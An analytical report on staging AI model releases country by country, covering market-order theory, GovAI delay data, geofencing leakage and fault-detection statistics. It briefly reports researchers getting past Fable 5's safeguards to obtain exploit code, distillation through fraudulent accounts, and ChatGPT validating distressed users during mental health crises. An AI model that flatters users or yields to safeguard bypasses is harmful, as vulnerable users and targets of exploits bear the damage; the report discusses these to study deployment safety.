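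Oded Shenkar, the index's best-known critic, set out in *Cultural Distance Revisited* (2001) to expose the hidden assumptions behind cultural distance, including symmetry. Because the formula squares the differences between countries, it puts the United States exactly as far from South Korea as South Korea is from the United States. Beugelsdijk and colleagues explain that real differences between countries may not work that way. An American developer's safety team probably has few people who can read a complaint in Korean, while a Korean developer would have less trouble with one in English.

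Beugelsdijk and colleagues add that distance between contexts can jump at a national border and can change over time. The answers Hofstede collected are about half a century old, and some of his scores are for regions rather than countries. Boyd's list gives one set of scores to "West Africa", meaning Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and another to an "Arab World" that includes both Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. China's scores are estimates. The data are therefore weakest for some of the countries where an American or European developer would most need them.

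Kogut and Singh admitted that the criticism of Hofstede's scales had "a sound basis", but they valued the size of his sample. Shenkar (2012) looked back on his own critique a decade later in *Beyond cultural distance* and described the assumptions behind the measure as illusions. Beugelsdijk and colleagues report his observation that most studies cited his criticism to acknowledge the problem, then used the index anyway. They also calculated distances for all country pairs with available data and found that the choice of cultural framework, such as Hofstede's or a competitor's, mattered more than the method of calculation.

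Even a perfect measure of culture might not predict how a product spreads. Stremersch and Tellis found in 2004 that wealth explained differences in sales growth across Europe better than culture did. A developer that wanted fast sales would therefore have a reason to start in rich countries. Starting there would also give it many users quickly, which helps it find rare faults. But a developer can't tell from a country's wealth whether people there will report what goes wrong.

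A developer might learn more from a single dimension than from the whole index. Beugelsdijk and colleagues recommend the combined index only for arguments about distance in general, and a separate dimension for arguments about that dimension. In countries with high power distance, according to LibreTexts, bosses make decisions without consulting employees. Malaysia scores 104 on this dimension and Austria 11. A clerk in a high-scoring country might hesitate to report that the AI system her manager had just bought was giving customers false information. This is only a hypothesis, but a developer could test it by comparing complaints per user across countries where it already operates.

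### The order AI companies have followed

In 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) compared AI releases in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Its paper, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, covers 375 releases of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

Of the releases, 11 per cent came to the EU later than to the United States or never came, and the figure for the UK was 7 per cent. The rest were not late, so these companies normally use something close to sprinkler entry, at least across the Atlantic. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26 per cent in the EU and about 15 per cent in the UK.

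Delays rarely affected the most capable model at the time. GovAI found that the UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The EU waited once, for 71 days, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ranked highest. Only the web app was late; EU developers could build the model into their products from the same day as US developers.

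That case shows that delaying only the web app protects people very little. For 71 days, the United States was in effect the app's first market, and Anthropic could have fixed a fault found there before European consumers had access. But Europeans could already use the same model through another company's product. A real first stage would require delaying both the app and access through other companies' products.

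GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release and attributed 56 of them, or 82 per cent, mainly to regulation. The 68 apparently count a release twice if it was late in both the EU and the UK, since 11 and 7 per cent of 375 come to about 41 and 26, or 67 in total. Data protection law appears to have been the main obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have met more difficulty than text models. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready, which leaves three cases in neither group.

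The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, so the laws alone can't explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks the EU enforced its rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they apply to language models. If so, companies were avoiding uncertainty as much as strictness. A regulator that wants to host a first stage could improve its chances a good deal just by answering companies' questions quickly.

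GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period it studied, and became enforceable in August 2026, after that period ended. The researchers warned that enforcement could still create barriers (Figueiredo, 2026). Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies blame a wider range of laws, citing the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for large platforms) and data protection rules, depending on the product.

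GovAI assigned the causes "tentatively", by looking for the most likely reason in public sources. This works well when a regulator has publicly objected to a product, but less well when the company is the main source. Suppose a company holds back a voice assistant because its lawyers are worried about recordings and its engineers are unhappy with how it handles Greek. The company may prefer to talk about the legal concerns, particularly if it wants the law changed. GovAI allows for mixed motives by saying that regulation was the primary cause, not necessarily the only one, but public sources can't show how much each motive mattered to the company.

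The figures also weight flagship releases and minor variants equally, and they don't show the order among other countries, such as India, Brazil and Japan. GovAI counted delays but not incidents, so the study doesn't show whether waiting spared users in the EU or the UK any harm.

Delays have become less common. GovAI found that no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 was late to the EU or the UK. Possible explanations include more experienced legal departments, a stronger commercial motive to sell everywhere, and clearer guidance from regulators. Some models in that period went only to selected organisations, through trusted access. GovAI also reports that American export controls led Anthropic to pull Fable, a widely available model, along with the trusted-access version of its model Mythos. It suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier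 to European access than European regulation. A developer's own government could therefore change the order of countries the developer had planned.

### Three launches from 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released Sora, a tool that makes videos from written descriptions, in December 2024. A month later, Fortune (2025) noted that Sora had launched globally but was still unavailable in the EU and the UK. It blamed Europe's "stringent legal landscape" for this and for delays to Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. Britain is one of the closest countries to the United States on the Kogut–Singh index, so it would have been among the first to get Sora if cultural distance had set the order, but administrative distance made it one of the last.

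OpenAI started on a much smaller scale with Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. In January 2025 it opened Operator only to people in the United States who paid $200 a month for its Pro plan, and said that starting small was a way to keep the rollout safe and learn from users. About a month later, it extended Operator to Pro subscribers in Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and most other places where ChatGPT was available, but not the EU.

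This comes close to the safety proposal, because it is wave entry with a short first stage that OpenAI said it was using to learn. That reason explains why OpenAI started with few people, but not why they were in the United States. The first users were also unusual, because someone who pays 200 dollars a month for an AI subscription probably knows more about AI's weaknesses than most later users.

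OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India in August 2025 and in Indonesia the next month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company would learn from feedback in India before expanding. Indians could already use ChatGPT, so the trial could teach OpenAI about prices and usage limits but probably not much about new faults. (India had been a test market for AI before, when Microsoft tried out a forerunner of its Bing chatbot there.)

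OpenAI and Fortune gave legal, commercial and general safety reasons for these three launches. None of these reasons, and none of the causes GovAI listed, was that people in the chosen country would be better at reporting harm.

### Choosing a country for what it can teach

A developer could start in the country where a lawsuit or fine is least likely, where people are most likely to report incidents, or where users most resemble the people who will get the product later. These criteria can lead to different first markets.

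Suppose an AI medical assistant has two faults. A dosage fault harms 200 in every million users in every country. A language fault harms people who describe their symptoms in languages that are common in the later countries. Of the three candidates for the first stage, the language fault harms 400 in every million users in the representative country but only 20 in each of the other two. The developer can admit one million users in the first stage, and it investigates a fault after five reports. The whole example is invented, including the reporting fractions below.

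| First market | Reporting fraction | Reports of dosage fault | Reports of language fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest legal risk | 1% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Best incident reporting | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Most representative users | 2% | 4 | 8 |

In the country with the lowest legal risk, the developer sees two complaints, concludes that the launch went well and moves on without investigating either fault. In the country with the best reporting, it finds the dosage fault but misses the language fault. In the representative country, it finds the language fault but misses the dosage fault, because four reports of wrong doses are just too few to prompt an investigation.

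Suppose the developer instead admits half a million users in the country with the best reporting and half a million in the representative country. On average, it gets twelve reports of the dosage fault and five of the language fault, so it finds both without exposing more people. A first group of countries can combine strengths that no single country has, which is a reason to prefer wave entry to waterfall entry regardless of speed.

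The reporting fraction also determines how many people get hurt before the developer acts. If it acts after five reports, 50 incidents will have happened where 10 per cent are reported, 250 where 2 per cent are, and 500 where 1 per cent are. Representative users help the developer find a fault sooner, because incidents happen faster, but they don't reduce the number of people harmed before it is found. The developer therefore has a reason to improve reporting in a representative country before launching there, for instance by paying local clinics to record errors. If the fraction in the example rose from 2 to 5 per cent, launching in the representative country alone would be enough to find both faults.

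The low-risk country did worst because the example gave it poor reporting, and low legal risk and poor reporting may also go together in practice. Legal risk is low where injured people rarely sue, regulators have few powers and companies have no duty to disclose accidents. Lawsuits, regulators and mandatory disclosure also bring incidents to light, so a developer that releases in such a country is likely to learn less about the harm it causes.

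This doesn't hold everywhere. Legal risk can also be low because the rules are clear and the regulator is easy to talk to, and a country like that may have excellent reporting. GovAI's comparison of the UK with the EU suggests that clarity matters a lot. Strict law can also make it harder to learn from incidents. If data protection rules prevent a developer from keeping conversations, it may receive a complaint and have no record to investigate. A developer should look for a country where it can lawfully investigate and where users have somewhere to complain.

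Users in countries similar to the developer's own tend to send reports that are easy to understand but reveal few new faults. Australian users, for example, would probably send an American developer clear reports in English, but mostly about faults that American users had already found. After a US launch, Australia is therefore a good second country for confirming that a repair works, but a poor one for finding new faults.

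### Is it fair to be first?

In October 2017 Facebook began a test in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. The test moved posts by news organisations and other public pages from people's main news feed to a separate feed, unless the publisher paid to promote them. Publishers in the six countries complained that they had lost much of their audience overnight. Stevan Dojčinović, the editor of a Serbian investigative news site, wrote in the *New York Times* that his democracy was not Mark Zuckerberg's laboratory.

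Facebook ended the test in March 2018. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the news feed, wrote that people were less satisfied with the posts they saw and that the separate feeds hadn't helped them connect with friends and family. He also acknowledged complaints that the test had made important information harder to find and that Facebook had explained it badly. He said the company would change how it chose where to test new products.

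The test worked as a staged release, because Facebook tried a harmful change in six countries, found that people disliked it and spared everyone else. Dojčinović objected to exactly this. The experiment harmed Serbs, who hadn't been asked, and mainly benefited people in larger countries. Facebook also had little revenue at risk, because the six countries brought in a small part of its advertising income. A company that picks its first market because failure there would lose it little money will tend to pick people whose losses don't affect it much.

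The usual reply is that someone must go first. If Facebook had changed the feed everywhere at once, Serbian publishers would have suffered just as much, and so would publishers everywhere else. The reply holds if the developer would find the fault equally soon whether it released everywhere at once or country by country. In that case, the first country is no worse off for going first, and the other countries benefit.

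The reply fails if the fault is discovered only after a certain amount of use. In the twenty-country example, when discovery took 80 country-months, waterfall entry left the first country exposed about five times as long as a simultaneous launch would have, while thirteen countries were never exposed. Whether people in the first market are being used for the benefit of others therefore depends partly on how quickly a few users can reveal a fault.

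Going first can also benefit a country. John Lidiard, a co-author of GovAI's study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider the risk that regulation delays their citizens' and businesses' access to the latest models. From this point of view, the EU lost out when Sora arrived late, and Americans benefited from getting it early. The Facebook test differed because the publishers got nothing in return for the risk. A country that receives a useful medical assistant a year early gets at least some benefit in return for being exposed to its faults first.

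Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that some country has to be first, not which one. The developer's home country is a good candidate because its courts and legislators can reach the company directly, its journalists are close by, and the company can't easily ignore an angry public there. OpenAI released Operator first in its home country. A developer that starts elsewhere could ask the government for consent in advance, publish what it is testing, and promise to pay for damage. A government that can refuse is in a better position than the six countries were in 2017. However, its consent isn't the same as each user's consent, and a poor country may accept bad terms to get early access.

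The countries where it is fairest to release first are often also the ones where the developer can learn most, because a country with a free press and working courts can both protect its people and report what happens to them. Fairness and learning conflict when the most representative users live in countries that can do neither. Leaving those countries out of the first group protects them at the start, but they later receive a product that has been fixed for other countries' languages and hospitals. Including them fairly means paying for the reporting they lack and keeping the number of users there small until that reporting works.

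## Keeping a release inside one country

The first stage of a release protects other countries only if people in them can't use the product yet. A developer can check users' location, residence or citizenship, but researchers have found a good deal of use in countries where a product wasn't officially available. For safety, who gets access anyway matters more than how many people do.

### Location, residence and nationality

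If a developer has launched a model only in Canada, who can use it depends on whether the developer checks location, residence or nationality. A Kenyan citizen who lives in Toronto and is on holiday in Lisbon would get access only if the developer checks residence.

| What the developer checks | What it establishes | Result for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The country the connection appears to come from | Portugal |
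| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued the card | Canada |
| Phone number | The country the number belongs to | Canada |
| Identity document | Who she is and, if it is a passport, one of her nationalities | Kenya, from her passport |
| Company registration and ownership | Where the paying organisation is based and who controls it | Canada, if a Canadian hospital pays |

The network address is the only evidence of where the user is now, and the developer can check it at every request without asking her for anything. Her card and phone number are weak evidence of where she lives, since many emigrants keep a card or number from home.

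An identity document is the best evidence of who someone is, but it doesn't always prove nationality. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists passports, driver's licences and national identity cards as acceptable, and says users may also have to take a live selfie. But foreigners can usually get a driver's licence in the country where they live, and a passport shows only one nationality. The nurse may also have a Canadian passport.

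Ownership matters when the user is a company. Anthropic already barred companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from its commercial services, RTÉ reported, but some of them kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an excluded region. A Singapore firm majority-owned by a Chinese company is now barred, wherever its staff work.

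For a safety stage, residence is usually the best of these criteria. Whatever her nationality, the nurse would use the product in a Canadian hospital, its mistakes would affect Canadian patients, and a Canadian regulator would hear the complaints. The developer has to infer residence from her card, her phone number and the place she usually connects from. It will sometimes lock her out on holiday or let in a Portuguese tourist in Toronto, but neither error does much damage to the stage.

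Stricter checks would reduce such errors but lose users. Anthropic began asking some consumers for identity documents in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic describes the checks as limited to "a few use cases" and accepts only original, physical documents. A developer that required this of everybody in the first market would lose people who have no valid document or don't want to send a picture of their face to an AI company's contractor. The remaining users would probably be less like the users in later countries.

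### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the US government ordered a developer to sort its users by nationality, and the developer couldn't do it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. That Friday, it received a US export-control directive. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls it the first to target specific AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

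Anthropic suspended both models for all users, including Americans, because the directive took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

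The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese competitor.

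On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

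The episode is strong evidence that a developer can't introduce a nationality check overnight. Anthropic already excluded whole countries and had been checking some users' documents for two months. But it described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it could hardly check that many people's documents in one Friday evening. Checking locations wouldn't have helped either, because a French student in Boston connects from an American network address and probably has an American phone number and bank card.

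Business customers made the task even harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the controls can extend to "deemed exports", in which a foreigner gets access to controlled technology while in the United States. A company might therefore have to know the nationality of every employee and contractor whose work reaches the model, even through an internal tool that sends requests automatically.

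Anthropic never tried to keep Fable 5 inside one country during those 18 days, so the case doesn't show how well ordinary geofencing would have worked. If the order had barred access from outside the United States, Anthropic could have started with the methods it already used to exclude countries. Some people abroad would still have got in, and the government might not have accepted that. Such leaks are tolerable in a staged release, because a few thousand users in the wrong country add little to the total harm.

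### How much use gets through

The most detailed measurements of leakage are from 2023 and 2024 and cover early versions of ChatGPT. They are out of date because developers have since changed their checks, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurements for a current model.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month. For those four weeks, Italy was like a country outside the first market, while its neighbours had access. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from other EU countries to estimate what Italians would have done without the ban. Italian searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, were 52 points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the working week. These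 points measure searches relative to other searches in the same country and period, not the share of Italians searching. One kind of connection to the anonymity network Tor rose by 9 to 10 per cent, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

In the same paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about 50 per cent less likely to publish a software release in the first two business days of the ban, but their output then recovered. The researchers took the quick recovery as a sign that programmers had found ways around the block.

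Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the earlier paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which used broader measures of output for over 36,000 users and found no significant overall drop. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban. Without a drop, the recovery can't be evidence that people got around the ban. The remaining evidence is the search and Tor data, which Kreitmeir and Raschky call tentative. They had no daily figures for the use of virtual private networks, so we know that many Italians quickly became interested in getting around the ban, but not how many did. Italians had also had ChatGPT for four months before they lost it, and people who have never used a product may try less hard to get it.

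Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) came closer to measuring actual use in *Where there's a will there's a way*. They studied scientists in countries that OpenAI excluded, including China, Russia and Iran. Opening an early ChatGPT account required a network address and a phone number in a permitted country, so their study tests those two checks.

The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of scientific abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. In August 2023 it flagged about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access to ChatGPT. For preprints from before ChatGPT existed, it had wrongly flagged between 2 and 4.5 per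 cent in both groups, so its errors can't explain the gap. Legal Chinese chatbots can't explain it either, because the first major one opened to the general public only on 31 August.

After adjusting for subject and month, Bao and colleagues found that preprints from excluded countries were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be flagged in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points more likely in a sample mostly from fields such as computing, physics and mathematics. These estimates use data up to March 2024, by which time Chinese scientists had lawful alternatives. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. But the regression for biology and medicine implies that the classifier flagged only about 3 per cent of preprints in those weeks. That is hardly more than its error rate, so there was very little use to compare.

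Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. This goes a little beyond their evidence, because Chinese scientists might have used ChatGPT even more if it had been legal. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still higher where OpenAI gave no access. That helps, but scientists in China may still have wanted the tool more than those in Japan. The researchers also acknowledge that scientists may be better than other workers at getting around the restrictions, or more eager to do so. The study does establish that two routine checks failed to keep out a large group of educated people with a strong reason to want the product.

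In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that three Chinese AI companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 700 exchanges per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

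Anthropic made these counts and attributions itself, and they include only the accounts it detected. They don't show what share of Claude's users were in excluded countries, but they suggest that a well-funded organisation in such a country might wait about a day for a new model, even if the developer plans to launch there months later.

### Which leaks matter

Suppose 10 million people in the closed countries would use a medical assistant if they could, and a fault in it harms 600 in every million users. Without a border, the fault would harm 6,000 of them. If 5 per cent get through, it would harm 300, and if half get through, 3,000. Even a border that many people get past prevents a lot of accidental harm, because each ordinary user who gets through adds only a little to the total.

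Now suppose that ten criminal groups in the closed countries want to use an agent to break into hospital networks, and that the border has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one. If their chances are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one gets in. The groups also have more money and patience than a student who wants help with an essay. One group may be enough to do most of the damage, and it can attack hospitals in any country, so the border would have to stop almost every group to provide much protection.

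Geofencing can still keep out casual misusers. Determined ones can get around it, and some people who intend harm will live in the first country anyway, so a developer needs to have safeguards in the model and monitoring of account activity ready before releasing there.

Besides causing extra harm, ordinary leakage makes the developer's incident records less accurate and less complete. If a user in Spain reports an incident from an account that appears to be Canadian, the developer will record it as Canadian and may look for its cause in the wrong health system. But she probably won't report it, because a complaint would reveal that she had broken the terms of service. A developer could recover some of these reports by asking people where they were when the incident happened and promising not to close their accounts for answering.

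### Resale through cloud platforms

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms, which puts another company between the developer and the businesses that build the model into their products. The developer then knows even less about where the final users are.

Developers restrict where their models are used mainly by contract. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's Vertex platform allowed customers and their users to use the service only in countries that Anthropic supported (Anthropic, 2024). A developer could stage a release by listing one country at first and adding others later, but it would then depend on every business in the chain to check its own users. A software firm in Toronto with customers in forty countries has little reason to turn away the customers in thirty-nine of them to comply with another company's safety policy.

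Cloud companies also offer a choice of "region". Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* explains that a regional service keeps data storage and processing within a chosen area. This can satisfy a law about where data may go, but it doesn't restrict where users are, so someone in Nairobi can still use a product that runs on servers in Frankfurt.

Resale also makes a release harder to halt. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it was available first in Anthropic's own products, and Anthropic said it would restore access through the three cloud platforms as quickly as possible. During the suspension, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to the suspended models through a managed service or secondary platform. A developer that stops a release after an incident needs to know that every reseller has stopped too, because if one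 hasn't, the response lag is longer than the developer's own records show.

The safest course is to keep a new model off cloud platforms during the first stage, or to admit only businesses whose customers are all in the first market. Both options reduce sales. They also limit what the developer learns early on, because many people will use the model only through a product from their bank or hospital, and the developer won't hear about faults that appear in those products until a later stage.

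### Weights that anyone can download

A developer can't stage a release by country once the weights are public, because people can copy them across any border. With a hosted model, the developer can check a user's location at every request, but with downloadable weights it can check only once, at the download, and only on its own site.

A licence can forbid use in certain countries. A large company with a legal department will probably obey it, but other people may ignore it. If the developer finds a fault in month four, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. By then, the countries that were supposed to benefit from the delay may already be using the faulty model.

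A leak from a hosted model can end the same way. The three Chinese companies were using Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that if their makers publish the weights, dangerous capabilities can spread beyond any government's control. The copy may be weaker than the original, but the original developer can't affect it by halting the release or changing its later stages. During a first stage, a developer therefore has more reason to look for groups of accounts that systematically collect the model's answers than to look for tourists and emigrants.

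## What a first market can reveal

A first market reveals frequent harms within hours or days, but it hardly ever reveals the rarest ones. For the harms in between, the wait depends on how often incidents happen, how many people use the product and what share of incidents gets recorded. A developer can use a rule from medical statistics to estimate how long the first stage has to be.

### How much use it takes to find a fault

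Let r be the probability that one person's use of the product for one week, a "user-week", leads to an incident of a particular kind, and let q be the reporting fraction. Each user-week then produces a recorded incident with probability rq. If incidents are independent of each other, the probability that n user-weeks produce no record at all is (1 − rq)ⁿ. The developer has a 95 per cent chance of at least one record once this has fallen to 5 per cent. When rq is small, that happens at

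n ≈ 3/(rq)

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

Doctors call this the "rule of three" and usually apply it the other way round, to complications they haven't seen yet. According to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), if none of n patients has had a complication, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its risk is 3/n, provided n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death therefore can't rule out a death rate of 1 in 100. The paper credits the formula to Hanley, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls its origin unknown and traces it back to 1975 in the medical literature. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact version as (1 − π)ⁿ = α, where π is the upper limit and α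 is 5 per cent.

Surgeons generally know when a patient has died during an operation, so for them q, the share of incidents they learn about, is close to one. An AI developer hears about only some of the incidents its product causes. If it hears about a tenth of them, it needs ten times as much use to have the same chance of finding the fault as it would if it heard about them all.

### The same fault under three patterns

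Suppose a developer wants to enter twenty countries, each with 2 million weekly users. Its product has a fault that causes one incident per million user-weeks. People report a tenth of the incidents, and the response lag is four weeks. These figures are illustrative. The developer needs 3 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.1), or 30 million user-weeks, for a 95 per cent chance of a first report. The table assumes the developer enters no more countries until it has fixed the fault.

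| Pattern | Countries open | Weeks to detection | Weeks to the fix | Expected incidents by the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | 1 | 15 | 19 | 38 |
| Wave | 5 | 3 | 7 | 70 |
| Sprinkler | 20 | 0.75 | 4.75 | 190 |

The last column is the sum of two parts:

expected incidents = 3/q + r·U·L

Here U is the number of weekly users in the open countries and L is the response lag in weeks. The harm before detection is 30 incidents in all three patterns. As in the earlier twenty-country example, staging reduces only the harm during the response lag, which is 8 incidents with one country open, 40 with five and 160 with twenty.

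Waterfall entry gains far more here than the 13 per cent it gained there. The sprinkler developer now finds the fault in about five days instead of four months, so most of the harm happens during the four weeks of repair. If it could fix the fault in one week, the totals would be 32, 40 and 70.

If people reported half of the incidents instead of a tenth, only 6 would happen before detection, and one country would be enough to find the fault in three weeks. With a tenth reported, a fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to find but still harms about 30 people before it is detected.

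The 15-week wait in the table gives near certainty of a report from one country, but on average the first report would come after five weeks. The waits in the table may also be too short, because a single report may not persuade anyone that there is a fault. If the developer waits for five reports, as in the medical assistant example, it needs about 92 million user-weeks for a 95 per cent chance of getting them. That takes 46 weeks in one country, nine in five countries and a little over two in twenty.

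Even 15 weeks is longer than the three months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and leading developers were still releasing new models every few months in 2026. A fix would take seven weeks with five countries, which is short enough to arrive before the next release, but 19 weeks with one country, which is often too long. For faults of about this frequency, wave entry is therefore more practical than waterfall entry, although it leads to 32 more incidents.

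### Common harms

The best public figures on how often people in serious trouble use an AI product come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

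One small country is enough to reveal problems as common as signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. In a country with 2 million weekly users, a rate of 0.07 per cent for psychosis or mania is 1,400 people a week, and a rate of 0.15 per cent for suicidal planning is 3,000. If the developer recorded a tenth of these cases, it would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the first sign of suicidal planning within two hours of launch, and the first sign of psychosis or mania within four. If it recorded only one case in a thousand, it would need about one week for suicidal planning and two for psychosis or mania.

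OpenAI was slow to notice psychological distress among ChatGPT users, even with hundreds of millions of them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one of the first signs came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The reporting fraction for distress was therefore close to zero, and adding more users would not have made up for that.

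Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In August 2025, about five months after the emails, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users told it. In the three-pattern example, a similar response lag of 20 weeks would lead to 70 expected incidents for the waterfall, 230 for the wave and 830 for the sprinkler.

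However, OpenAI's percentages count people who show signs of distress, many of whom would have been distressed without ChatGPT, so they don't measure the rate of incidents in which ChatGPT made matters worse. They are also hard to measure accurately. A classifier that caught every user with signs of psychosis or mania but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 14 unaffected people for each affected one. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the figures significantly.

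OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer percentages. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week but doesn't say how many show signs of distress. By September 2026, OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users. If the percentages hadn't changed, 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

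### Catastrophic misuse

Nobody has measured how often people use AI to cause a catastrophe, such as an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals. Suppose it happens once per 10 billion user-weeks and investigators always discover the AI's role. The developer would then need 30 billion user-weeks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. One country with 2 million users would take almost 290 years to reach that total, and all twenty together would take 14. But a product with a billion weekly users would, on average, contribute to one such attack every ten weeks.

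A first stage without an attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. After 15 weeks without one in a single country, the rule of three puts the upper limit of the risk at one attack per 10 million user-weeks. If the true rate were that high, a product with a billion weekly users would be involved in 100 attacks a week.

The rule also assumes that every user-week carries the same small risk, but nearly all of the danger comes from a few people. Those people may not live in the first market, and those who do can wait until the developer monitors use less closely.

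The developer could count failed attempts instead of successful attacks. If there were a thousand attempts for every success and the developer recorded all of them, it would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one attempt in the first country within 15 weeks. It would then know that somebody was trying, but not whether the next person would succeed. To find that out, it has to test the model's abilities and safeguards itself, which it can do before launching anywhere.

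### How much goes unreported

Doctors often report less than a tenth of the side effects of drugs. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had counted reactions intensively and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94 per cent had not. In studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median unreported share was 85 per cent.

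People don't reliably report even severe events. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4 per cent of the cases reached the national monitoring programme.

The share of cases reported can also vary for the same reaction. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) compared reports to the American system with the number of cases expected from medical records. VAERS received reports of 13 per cent of the expected cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after ordinary flu vaccines, but 76 per cent after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. Perhaps doctors were more alert during the pandemic. If so, a developer could increase the share of incidents reported in its first market by telling doctors, teachers and users what to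 look for.

The next table applies these fractions to the fault in the three-pattern example, with one country open.

| Reporting as good as for | Reporting fraction | Weeks to detection | Incidents by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis in Canada | 4% | 38 | 75 |
| Adverse drug reactions, median study | 6% | 25 | 50 |
| Specific serious drug reactions, median study | 15% | 10 | 20 |
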